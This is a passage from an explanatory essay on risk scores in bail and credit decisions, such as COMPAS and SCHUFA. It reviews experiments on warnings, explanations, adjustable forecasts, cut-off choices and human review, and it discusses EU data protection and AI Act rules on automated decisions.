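In the second experiment, the warning cut mistakes by almost half. It also made people more likely to say they had noticed the AI's errors (93% of the warned participants, compared with 81.6% of the others). But the warned participants who had noticed errors didn't estimate a significantly higher error rate than the others (24.4% against 20.5%).

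Counting the people who noticed nothing as 0% widens the gap to about 23% against 17%, which by a rough calculation would be statistically significant. The warning may therefore have changed beliefs after all, but in the wrong direction, since the true rate was 16.7%. (Someone who noticed no errors may still have assumed that there were some, so 0% is probably too low.)

The third experiment repeated the second, with less encouraging results. While the AI was on, the warned participants made almost as many mistakes as the others. The warning also made little difference to whether people noticed errors (85% against 81%) or to their average estimates of the error rate (20.0% against 19.3%).

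After the AI was switched off, people who had used it without a warning still made significantly more mistakes than people who had never used it, but people who had been warned did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning stops people from adopting the AI's bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other at this stage, which weakens that evidence.

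Most worryingly, people often followed advice they could have recognised as wrong. Participants misclassified about a third of these samples with the AI's advice, compared with 4% without it, even though most of them had noticed that the AI made errors and could estimate how many. A judge can't tell from the file whether a prediction of reoffending is wrong, so a warning would probably help even less in court.

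People were about as likely to follow the AI when it diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have as when it missed one. The difference wasn't significant in either experiment. But the participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and they may not have thought much about the consequences.

### Does it help to see how the model works?

An explanation can give people reasons to trust or doubt a prediction, which error rates and warnings don't. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can see how it works. The 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accurate predictions.

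The model resembled SCHUFA's new score in that it added up a separate contribution from each factor:

prediction = starting value + contribution of temperature + contribution of time of day + …

All participants learned that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average. Half of them also saw graphs of how each factor affected the prediction. Some participants then had to choose whether to use the model. Among them, 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs used it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who used it from 51.1% to 73.9%.

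People who had seen the graphs also made slightly more accurate predictions, with an average error of 109 bicycles instead of 116, but this difference wasn't significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting such a small effect would have taken 1,289 participants, so the experiment can't rule out that transparency helps a little. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so some may not have studied them.

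#### Showing people a tool's bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) gave people a different kind of explanation. They asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles came from the Broward County data on COMPAS. The researchers adjusted the profiles so that black and white candidates, and men and women, had reoffended equally often.

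Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations were simulated and right exactly half the time. The charts came from a random number generator, so they contained no useful information about the candidates.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
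| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| PPV of decisions to deny parole | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gap in accuracy between black and white candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The charts didn't make decisions more accurate overall, and they made the system harder to use. They also didn't significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI (58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it). But Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, because the gaps between groups shrank, and improved decisions to deny parole, because the positive predictive value rose.

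There is a simpler explanation for the smaller gaps, which is that participants made more decisions in each successive column. The researchers measured the gap for each person separately and ignored its direction. Even someone with no bias will, by chance, be right more often about one group than the other, and the fewer decisions they make, the larger this gap tends to be:

expected gap ≈ 2 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ (πn))

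Here p is the share of correct decisions and n is the number of decisions about each racial group. With p = 0.6 and n = 4, 8 and 16, an unbiased participant would show average gaps of about 28, 20 and 14 points. The observed gaps are 27, 17 and 11 points. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the difference in the number of decisions had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that this difference could account for nearly all the improvement.

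The rise in PPV may have a similar cause. Half the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. Yet the average PPV for decisions made alone is 45.3%. This figure averages each person's PPV, which varies a lot when based on only eight decisions and is undefined for anyone who denied nobody parole. If the researchers counted those people's PPV as 0%, the average would rise as people made more decisions, with or without a chart.

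#### Explaining one prediction

The graphs showed how the whole model worked and the charts showed its supposed bias, but neither experiment explained an individual prediction. Daish and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to doing so. Zhang and colleagues showed people how much each factor contributed to an AI's prediction of someone's income, and found no significant effect on trust. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but didn't make people more accurate.

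A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI perform together. The small exception is in Green and Chen's experiment, where the group that received explanations about borrowers relied more on the tool's better predictions.

These results may be disappointing partly because an explanation can be just as clear for a wrong prediction as for a right one. An explanation that COMPAS rated Brisha Borden as high-risk because of her age and record would be accurate, even though she didn't reoffend. Readers can spot a mistake from an explanation only if they know something that contradicts it, such as that the tool used a wrong entry or missed an important fact. Explanations are therefore most useful to the person being scored, who knows their own circumstances best.

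### What can a borrower find out?

European law gives people a right to an explanation of their credit scores, but not to an error rate. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) describes the case in which the European Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused to extend an Austrian woman's 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had given her a low score. When she asked the bureau about it, the bureau sent her a score that showed excellent creditworthiness and refused to explain further, claiming trade secrecy.

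The EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court ruled that the bureau must explain, in clear language, how it used the woman's data to reach her score. It suggested that a bureau could show how the score would have changed if the person's data had been different. A complicated formula isn't enough, because most consumers couldn't follow it. Trade secrets don't automatically justify a bureau's refusal to explain, and a court can examine the information and decide what to disclose.

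Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that this helps consumers much. Independent experts could have used the formula to check the score, but the ruling gives consumers no right to the formula. The bureau can also choose the examples that make its score look most reasonable, and nobody without access to the model can tell what the bureau left out. Langenbucher and Bauer suggest that a neutral body inspect the model and produce standard explanations.

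Even honest what-if explanations wouldn't show how often a score is wrong. The man with 300,000 euros and a SCHUFA score of 695 was 14 points short of "good". An explanation could show him which change would have earned him those points, but not how many people with 695 points default, or how many reliable customers a lender would lose by refusing everyone with that score.

#### SCHUFA discloses the points but not the errors

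SCHUFA calls its new score the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks, but its page about the score doesn't give an error rate or the share of people at each score who default. The page does explain the scale and the twelve criteria, and it offers a tool that shows consumers how their own points add up. Consumers and companies also see the same score for the first time.

SCHUFA's old percentages gave some idea of how likely people with a similar record were to pay, although they weren't error rates either. SCHUFA could restore this information by publishing the default rate for each range of points.

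The published points haven't satisfied everyone. In June 2026, vzbv reported a selection of striking complaints that German consumer advice centres had received between March and May. Some people's scores had fallen when the new system began, although their finances and payment habits hadn't changed. One man said his score rose under the old system and fell sharply a day later under the new one. Others had asked SCHUFA for reasons and received only general information, and one said he had received no answer.

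People made these complaints even though SCHUFA has published how the points work. Many wanted to know why their rating had changed, but they can't work that out from the new table without the old formula, which SCHUFA kept secret. Others understood the criteria and rejected them. One man objected to losing points for regularly switching providers to save money, and another consumer asked what his flat had to do with his finances.

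Some complaints show how explanations can help correct errors in the data. One consumer disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. He could identify the problem because the score's criteria are public, but SCHUFA would correct the entry only if he supplied a registration certificate, which he had to pay for.

From November 2026, a new section of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act will regulate credit scoring in more detail, including how transparent it must be and which data it may use. The consumer federation says it is still unclear how to guarantee the quality and validity of the models.

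#### Accuracy figures for lenders

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of errors. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured that accuracy. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, though people could dispute whether a points table built with logistic regression counts as AI. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

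The provider gives the instructions for use to the bank, not to the bank's customers. The provider might also be able to comply by stating an AUC, but a bank can't work out from an AUC how many good customers it will refuse. The provider can't easily give that number, because each bank sets its own cut-off. To tell customers how often its refusals are wrong, a bank would have to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid, or approve some applicants below the cut-off and see whether they repay.

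## How should decisions be shared between people and tools?

A bank that sets its own cut-off decides which kind of mistake it will make more often. Organisations that use risk scores must also decide how freely staff may override the score, whether staff see it before forming their own judgement, and what happens when the person affected objects.

### Where should the cut-off go?

Suppose a tool gives a defendant a probability p of reoffending, and a court must either detain or release him. If the court detains him, there is a chance of 1 − p that he would not have reoffended. If it releases him, there is a chance of p that he will reoffend. Let C_FP be the harm of a false positive and C_FN the harm of a miss. On average:

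harm of detaining = (1 − p) × C_FP

harm of releasing = p × C_FN

Detaining him does less harm when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP. Rearranged, this gives a rule for the cut-off:

detain if p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Someone who thinks a missed reoffender is twice as bad as a wrongful detention should set it at 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. Someone who thinks the reverse should set it at 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two thirds.

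The next table applies the rule to Lansing's New York data, where the rearrest rates were 16.9% at low risk, 32.7% at medium risk and 53.8% at high risk.

| How bad is a miss, compared with a false positive? | Cut-off | Groups to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 67% | None |
| Equally bad | 50% | High |
| Twice as bad | 33% | High |
| Three times as bad | 25% | High and medium |
| Five times as bad | 17% | Everyone |

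People who disagree about the harms will therefore disagree about whom to flag, even if they agree about the risks. In the top and bottom rows, a court wouldn't need these risk groups, because it would treat everyone the same.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer how a court weighs errors from which groups it flags. A court that flags the medium-risk group is acting as if a miss were at least 2.1 times as bad as a false positive (67.3 ÷ 32.7), even if no one there has thought about it. If the court stated this number, other people could object to it.

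The rule needs accurate probabilities. Lansing's scale overestimated the risk of people in their mid-forties and older, so a court using it would flag too many of them at any cut-off. C_FN should also include only the harm that detention would prevent. If detention only delays a crime until after release, C_FN should be smaller than the full harm of the crime.

#### Whose harm counts?

Misses hurt potential victims and false positives hurt defendants, so a court has to weigh harms to different people. Someone who cared only about preventing crime would set C_FP to zero and detain everyone, while a defendant who cared only about his own freedom would set C_FN to zero and detain no one. Making the tool more accurate doesn't determine how much weight each harm should get.

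In credit, the lender usually sets the cut-off, but the customer bears much of the cost of a wrongful refusal. Suppose a lender earns 500 euros on a loan that the customer repays and loses 6,000 euros when a customer defaults. The lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 500 ÷ 6,500, or 7.7%. Now suppose that refusing a customer who would have repaid also costs that customer 1,500 euros, perhaps because the next lender charges more. The refusal then costs the two of them 2,000 euros in total, and the cut-off that accounts for both losses rises to 2,000 ÷ 8,000, or 25%.

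These amounts are invented, but the effect on refusals can be large. The table below applies both cut-offs to 1,000 applicants, using the accuracy of SCHUFA's old bank score, a default rate of 2.1% and the two bell curves from earlier.

| | Counting only the lender's losses | Counting the customer's losses too |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 7.7% | 25% |
| Applicants refused | 49 | 3 |
| … who would have repaid | 42 | 2 |
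| … who would have defaulted | 7 | 1 |
| Defaults among accepted applicants | 14 | 20 |

The lender has little reason to choose the right-hand column, because it would pay for six more defaults while the benefits would go to the 40 customers it would no longer refuse. Borrowers also have different interests. Reliable customers pay for other people's defaults through higher interest rates, and a refusal can protect someone from a debt they can't repay. This may be one reason Bansak and Paulson's respondents cared more about default rates than about false positives.

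#### Too many warnings

Lowering a cut-off may also make people take the tool's warnings less seriously. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes mathematical models of how judges might react to a tool. In one model, judges can act on only a limited number of warnings, so they follow the tool less when it rates more people as high-risk. In another, they follow it less after seeing it make mistakes.

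Lowering the cut-off for warnings could mean that judges detain fewer future reoffenders, if they act on a smaller share of the warnings. In the New York example, flagging 300 of 1,000 people includes 161 who go on to be rearrested, and flagging 600 includes 259. If judges acted on 80% of the warnings at the stricter cut-off but only 45% at the lower one, they would detain 129 future reoffenders in the first case and 117 in the second.

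Raji and Liu base their models on research in psychology and on "alert fatigue" among doctors, but they haven't measured these reactions in judges. They suggest that judges may follow a tool more when they see it in every case. If so, the trial in Dane County, where the judge saw the PSA in only half of cases, may not show what would happen if a court used it in every case.

### Should people be able to change the tool's answer?

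Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected that people avoid algorithms partly because they can't correct the algorithm when they think it's wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they asked people to predict students' results on a maths test or to rank US states by number of airline passengers. Participants chose between their own forecasts and a model's, and earned more for smaller errors. Some could adjust each of the model's forecasts by a limited amount, while others could only use them unchanged.

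| Task | Share who chose the model when they couldn't change it | Share who chose it when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| Test results, 816 people online | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |

In the last experiment, letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to 10. Two percentiles is hardly any control, since participants knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. People seem to want some say in the result and to care little how much they get. The bicycle experiment by Bohlen and colleagues also found that more people used a model they could adjust.

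A fourth experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasts after people have seen the model make mistakes. Participants first made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, and then learned how far off they had been. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied with their method, but people who could adjust them did not. When everyone chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

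The adjustments didn't make the forecasts noticeably better. In the second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, and people who used the forecasts unchanged had an average error of 18.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who could change the forecasts as much as they liked were off by an average of 20.3, and people who didn't use the model were off by 24.5. Participants chose these methods themselves, so more careful people may have chosen the better ones. Still, letting people adjust the model's forecasts seems to help mainly by getting them to use the model.

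#### Would this work for risk scores?

The freedom to make small adjustments matters less when the decision is yes or no. If the cut-off is 33% and a judge may change a risk estimate by up to 5 points, she can change the outcome only for defendants whose estimated risk is between 28% and 38%. Judges might notice this and be less impressed by that freedom than the participants were.

Dietvorst and colleagues also let some participants replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked, which is closer to a judge's override. These participants were about as willing to use the model as people who could make small adjustments to every forecast. But in the airline task, they were no more accurate than people who couldn't change its forecasts, partly because they made large changes that were wrong.

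A limit on adjustments would also prevent some useful corrections. Fildes and colleagues (2009), whom Dietvorst and colleagues cite, studied supply chain companies and found that experts' large adjustments tended to improve forecasts, while their small ones were unnecessary. A limit would block the large ones. For example, a judge who discovers that half of a defendant's criminal record belongs to someone else would need to change the score by more than 5 points.

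#### Is it good if people use the tool more?

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. If half of people would use an algorithm anyway, an effect of this size would raise the share to roughly 59%. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, which would raise the share to about 71%.

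Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task as more objective. Neither tells people how often the algorithm is wrong, so both could work just as well for a bad algorithm as for a good one. The effects are also measured by how much less people avoid algorithms, not by how many more of their decisions are right.

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was much better than the participants, so using it more made people more accurate. But in Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were wrong more often than the judge was. Without seeing the recommendations, the judge decided differently in about 30 of every 100 cases. If the judge was right in, say, 55% of those disagreements, following the PSA every time would add three wrong decisions per 100 cases. A court or bank should therefore compare a tool with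 its own staff before encouraging them to use it. As Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge, people might refuse to use a much less accurate model even if they could adjust it, and their reluctance would then be useful.

### What if people and tools decide separately?

Normally a person sees the tool's advice and then decides whether to accept it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a different procedure, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

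1. A person judges the case without seeing the tool's answer, and the tool judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and breaks the tie.

Nobody has to work out whether the tool's advice is right. People only have to judge the case itself.

Berger and colleagues tested this on ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, faked videos and criminal rearrest. They took answers people had given without advice, paired them in every possible way, and calculated what the tree would have decided. They then compared those decisions with the answers people gave after seeing the tool's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though the difference was negligible in one.

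The rearrest data come from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, in which laypeople judged offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Berger and colleagues used the answers of 271 people about 1,983 offenders. The tool predicted rearrest within three years and was correct for 67% of the offenders. The tree was correct 5.8 percentage points more often than people with advice, one of the largest gains in any dataset. It needed a second person in 38% of cases.

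#### Why the tree does better

People tend to stick to their first answer. Across the ten datasets, when the tool disagreed with someone, that person switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the tool was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. People were therefore weak at telling good advice from bad. Assuming normal distributions, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.62, which means people were slightly worse at judging the tools' advice than COMPAS is at predicting reoffending.

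When a person and the tool disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the tool's answer can break the tie without having an earlier answer of their own to defend. These tie-breakers sided with the tool 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. They were more likely than people who had already answered to side with the tool when it was wrong, but the tool was right in most disagreements. Per 100 cases, the tree gained about 8 correct decisions where the tool was right and lost about 4 where it was wrong.

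We can also calculate when the tree should work. Let h be the share of cases that a person gets right alone and t the share that the tool gets right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the formula that Berger and colleagues give simplifies to:

accuracy of the tree = h² + 2h(1 − h)t

The tree is exactly as accurate as a majority vote between two people and the tool, but it needs the second person only when their vote could change the result. If people are right 60% of the time and the tool 67%, the tree is right 68% of the time, hardly better than the tool alone. If people are right 65% of the time, the tree is right 73% of the time.

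The tree's real accuracy for rearrest is probably lower than this formula implies, because people and the tool tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person as accurate as the tool would disagree with it in 44% of cases, and a less accurate person would disagree more often. People actually disagreed with the tool in 38% of cases. Shared mistakes are to be expected, since both used the same facts, such as age and criminal record.

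#### Would it work in court?

Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given, so nobody has yet used the tree to decide these cases. The answers "without advice" weren't entirely independent of the tool, because participants had seen its predictions for earlier offenders and could have learned from them.

In this comparison, the tree also uses a second person's judgment in more than a third of cases, which may explain some of its gain. People with advice might do as well if they could consult a colleague about difficult cases. A busy bail court may not have a second judge available, although it could reserve its best forecasters for breaking ties.

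Skilled people gain little from the tree. In predicting rearrest, it beat advice by 11.5 percentage points among the least accurate third of participants, 3.2 points among the middle third, and 0.4 points among the most accurate third, and this last gain could be due to chance. A court whose judges already predict well would have little reason to use the tree.

A majority vote also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A court that considers wrongful detention worse could detain people only when the judge and the tool independently recommend it. The court would then wrongly detain fewer people but release more who go on to reoffend, so it would still have to decide how bad each mistake is.

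### Can software show people the right arguments?

Another approach is to keep the tool as an adviser and try to help people judge its advice. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, a large language model, to write short comments on a tool's predictions. Each comment explained how one fact about a person, such as a felony charge, might have influenced the prediction. GPT-4 had no information about how the tool worked, so these reasons were plausible but not necessarily the true ones.

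Showing people the comments did not significantly improve their accuracy, whether they saw the comments all at once or one at a time. In this experiment, 150 people predicted reoffending and 134 predicted income.

Li and colleagues then built a system that chooses which comments to show:

1. It predicts what the person would decide without help.
2. It combines this with the tool's recommendation to calculate a "target decision", which should be more accurate than either.
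3. It shows the comment that is most likely to move the person towards the target.
4. It repeats this until further comments would no longer help.

In a new experiment, 397 people predicted reoffending, some with advice from a tool that was right about 62% of the time in the researchers' tests. People who saw the selected comments accepted wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw only the tool's advice. They were also more accurate than people who had no advice or who saw comments chosen in other ways. But Li and colleagues don't report that they were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the tool's advice. They do report such a gain for predicting income, where the tool was more accurate.

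The system works largely by showing one side of the argument. When the aim was to get people to accept a prediction about reoffending, 69% of the comments it showed supported the prediction, compared with 15% when the aim was to get them to reject one. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups.

Even if the system is used with good intentions, it's unclear what the person contributes. The system calculates a target decision before the person sees any comments. If that decision is more accurate than the person's own, the system could show it and how it was calculated. A judge could then disagree openly, instead of seeing only the arguments most likely to persuade her.

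### What is human review good for?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and rely solely on automated processing. Companies may make such decisions only if they need them for a contract, a law allows them, or the person explicitly consents. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. A law that allows such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

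In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Court of Justice (CJEU) tested SCHUFA's claim that only its customers make decisions. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

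The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender would have to but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU's December 2023 ruling closed this gap by treating a score as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that credit bureaus must therefore comply with Article 22 too. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a general ban, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

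Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score depends on how much the score influences its decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, explains that the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". But the trial in Dane County showed that decisions can often agree with a score without being strongly influenced by it. A bank might refuse many people with low scores anyway because their income is too low.

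The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether German law allows this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. Other German courts have since ruled against SCHUFA. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that in March 2025 a court in Bamberg found one of SCHUFA's earlier scoring systems unlawful. A court in Bremen awarded 1,000 euros to a man who couldn't rent a home or get insurance because of his score.

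The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, whether or not anyone complains. For credit scoring, this duty and the duty to state accuracy won't apply until December 2027. Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, watch for the tendency to trust them too much, and override them.

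#### Reviewers often miss the errors

Both laws seem to be based on the idea that a person can improve on an automated decision. But participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice about as readily as right advice, and most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they overrode.

A reviewer with no extra information can't do much more than move the cut-off. In the earlier example, a lender that counted only its own losses refused 49 of 1,000 applicants, and 42 of those 49 would have repaid. If a reviewer reversed ten of these refusals at random, about nine of the ten customers would repay. The lender would still lose roughly 4,000 euros, because one or two defaults cost more than it earns from the others. If we also count the customers' losses, the reversals would do more good than harm, but raising the cut-off would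 do even better, because it would accept the refused applicants with the lowest risk.

#### Contesting a decision is different from checking it

Defenders of human review can reply that it provides accountability as well as catching errors. Berger and colleagues, who criticize how people use AI advice, note that a human expert can be held legally and ethically responsible and an algorithm can't. Someone who loses a flat or a loan can reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person wouldn't have decided any better than the algorithm.

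Review also lets people contest the decision. Langenbucher and Bauer explain that the CJEU's February 2025 ruling based the right to an explanation on this purpose, because people need to know how a company used their data before they can challenge the result. A borrower who objects can supply facts that neither the tool nor the reviewer had. The woman in the SCHUFA case said that some of her data were wrong, and a reviewer can check such a claim against documents without predicting anything.

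In most of the experiments on advice, participants had little or no information that the tool lacked, and no defendant or borrower could point out a mistake. The participants' poor results are a good reason to doubt that a routine check of every case will catch many errors, but a much weaker reason to doubt reviews that start with an objection and new evidence.

Still, contesting a decision helps only people who know about it and have the time and confidence to object. It also works better for wrong data than for wrong predictions, since a borrower can prove that she paid a bill but not that she will repay a loan. Most false positives are probably due to wrong predictions rather than wrong data, because even a tool with perfect data would wrongly flag many people.

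The argument about responsibility also has a weakness, because a recommendation lets people share the blame, as Albright suggested about bail judges. A reviewer who confirms a score and the company that made the tool can each blame the other for the decision. To prevent this, a lender could require reviewers to record their reasons, let them reverse refusals, and publish how often they reverse them.
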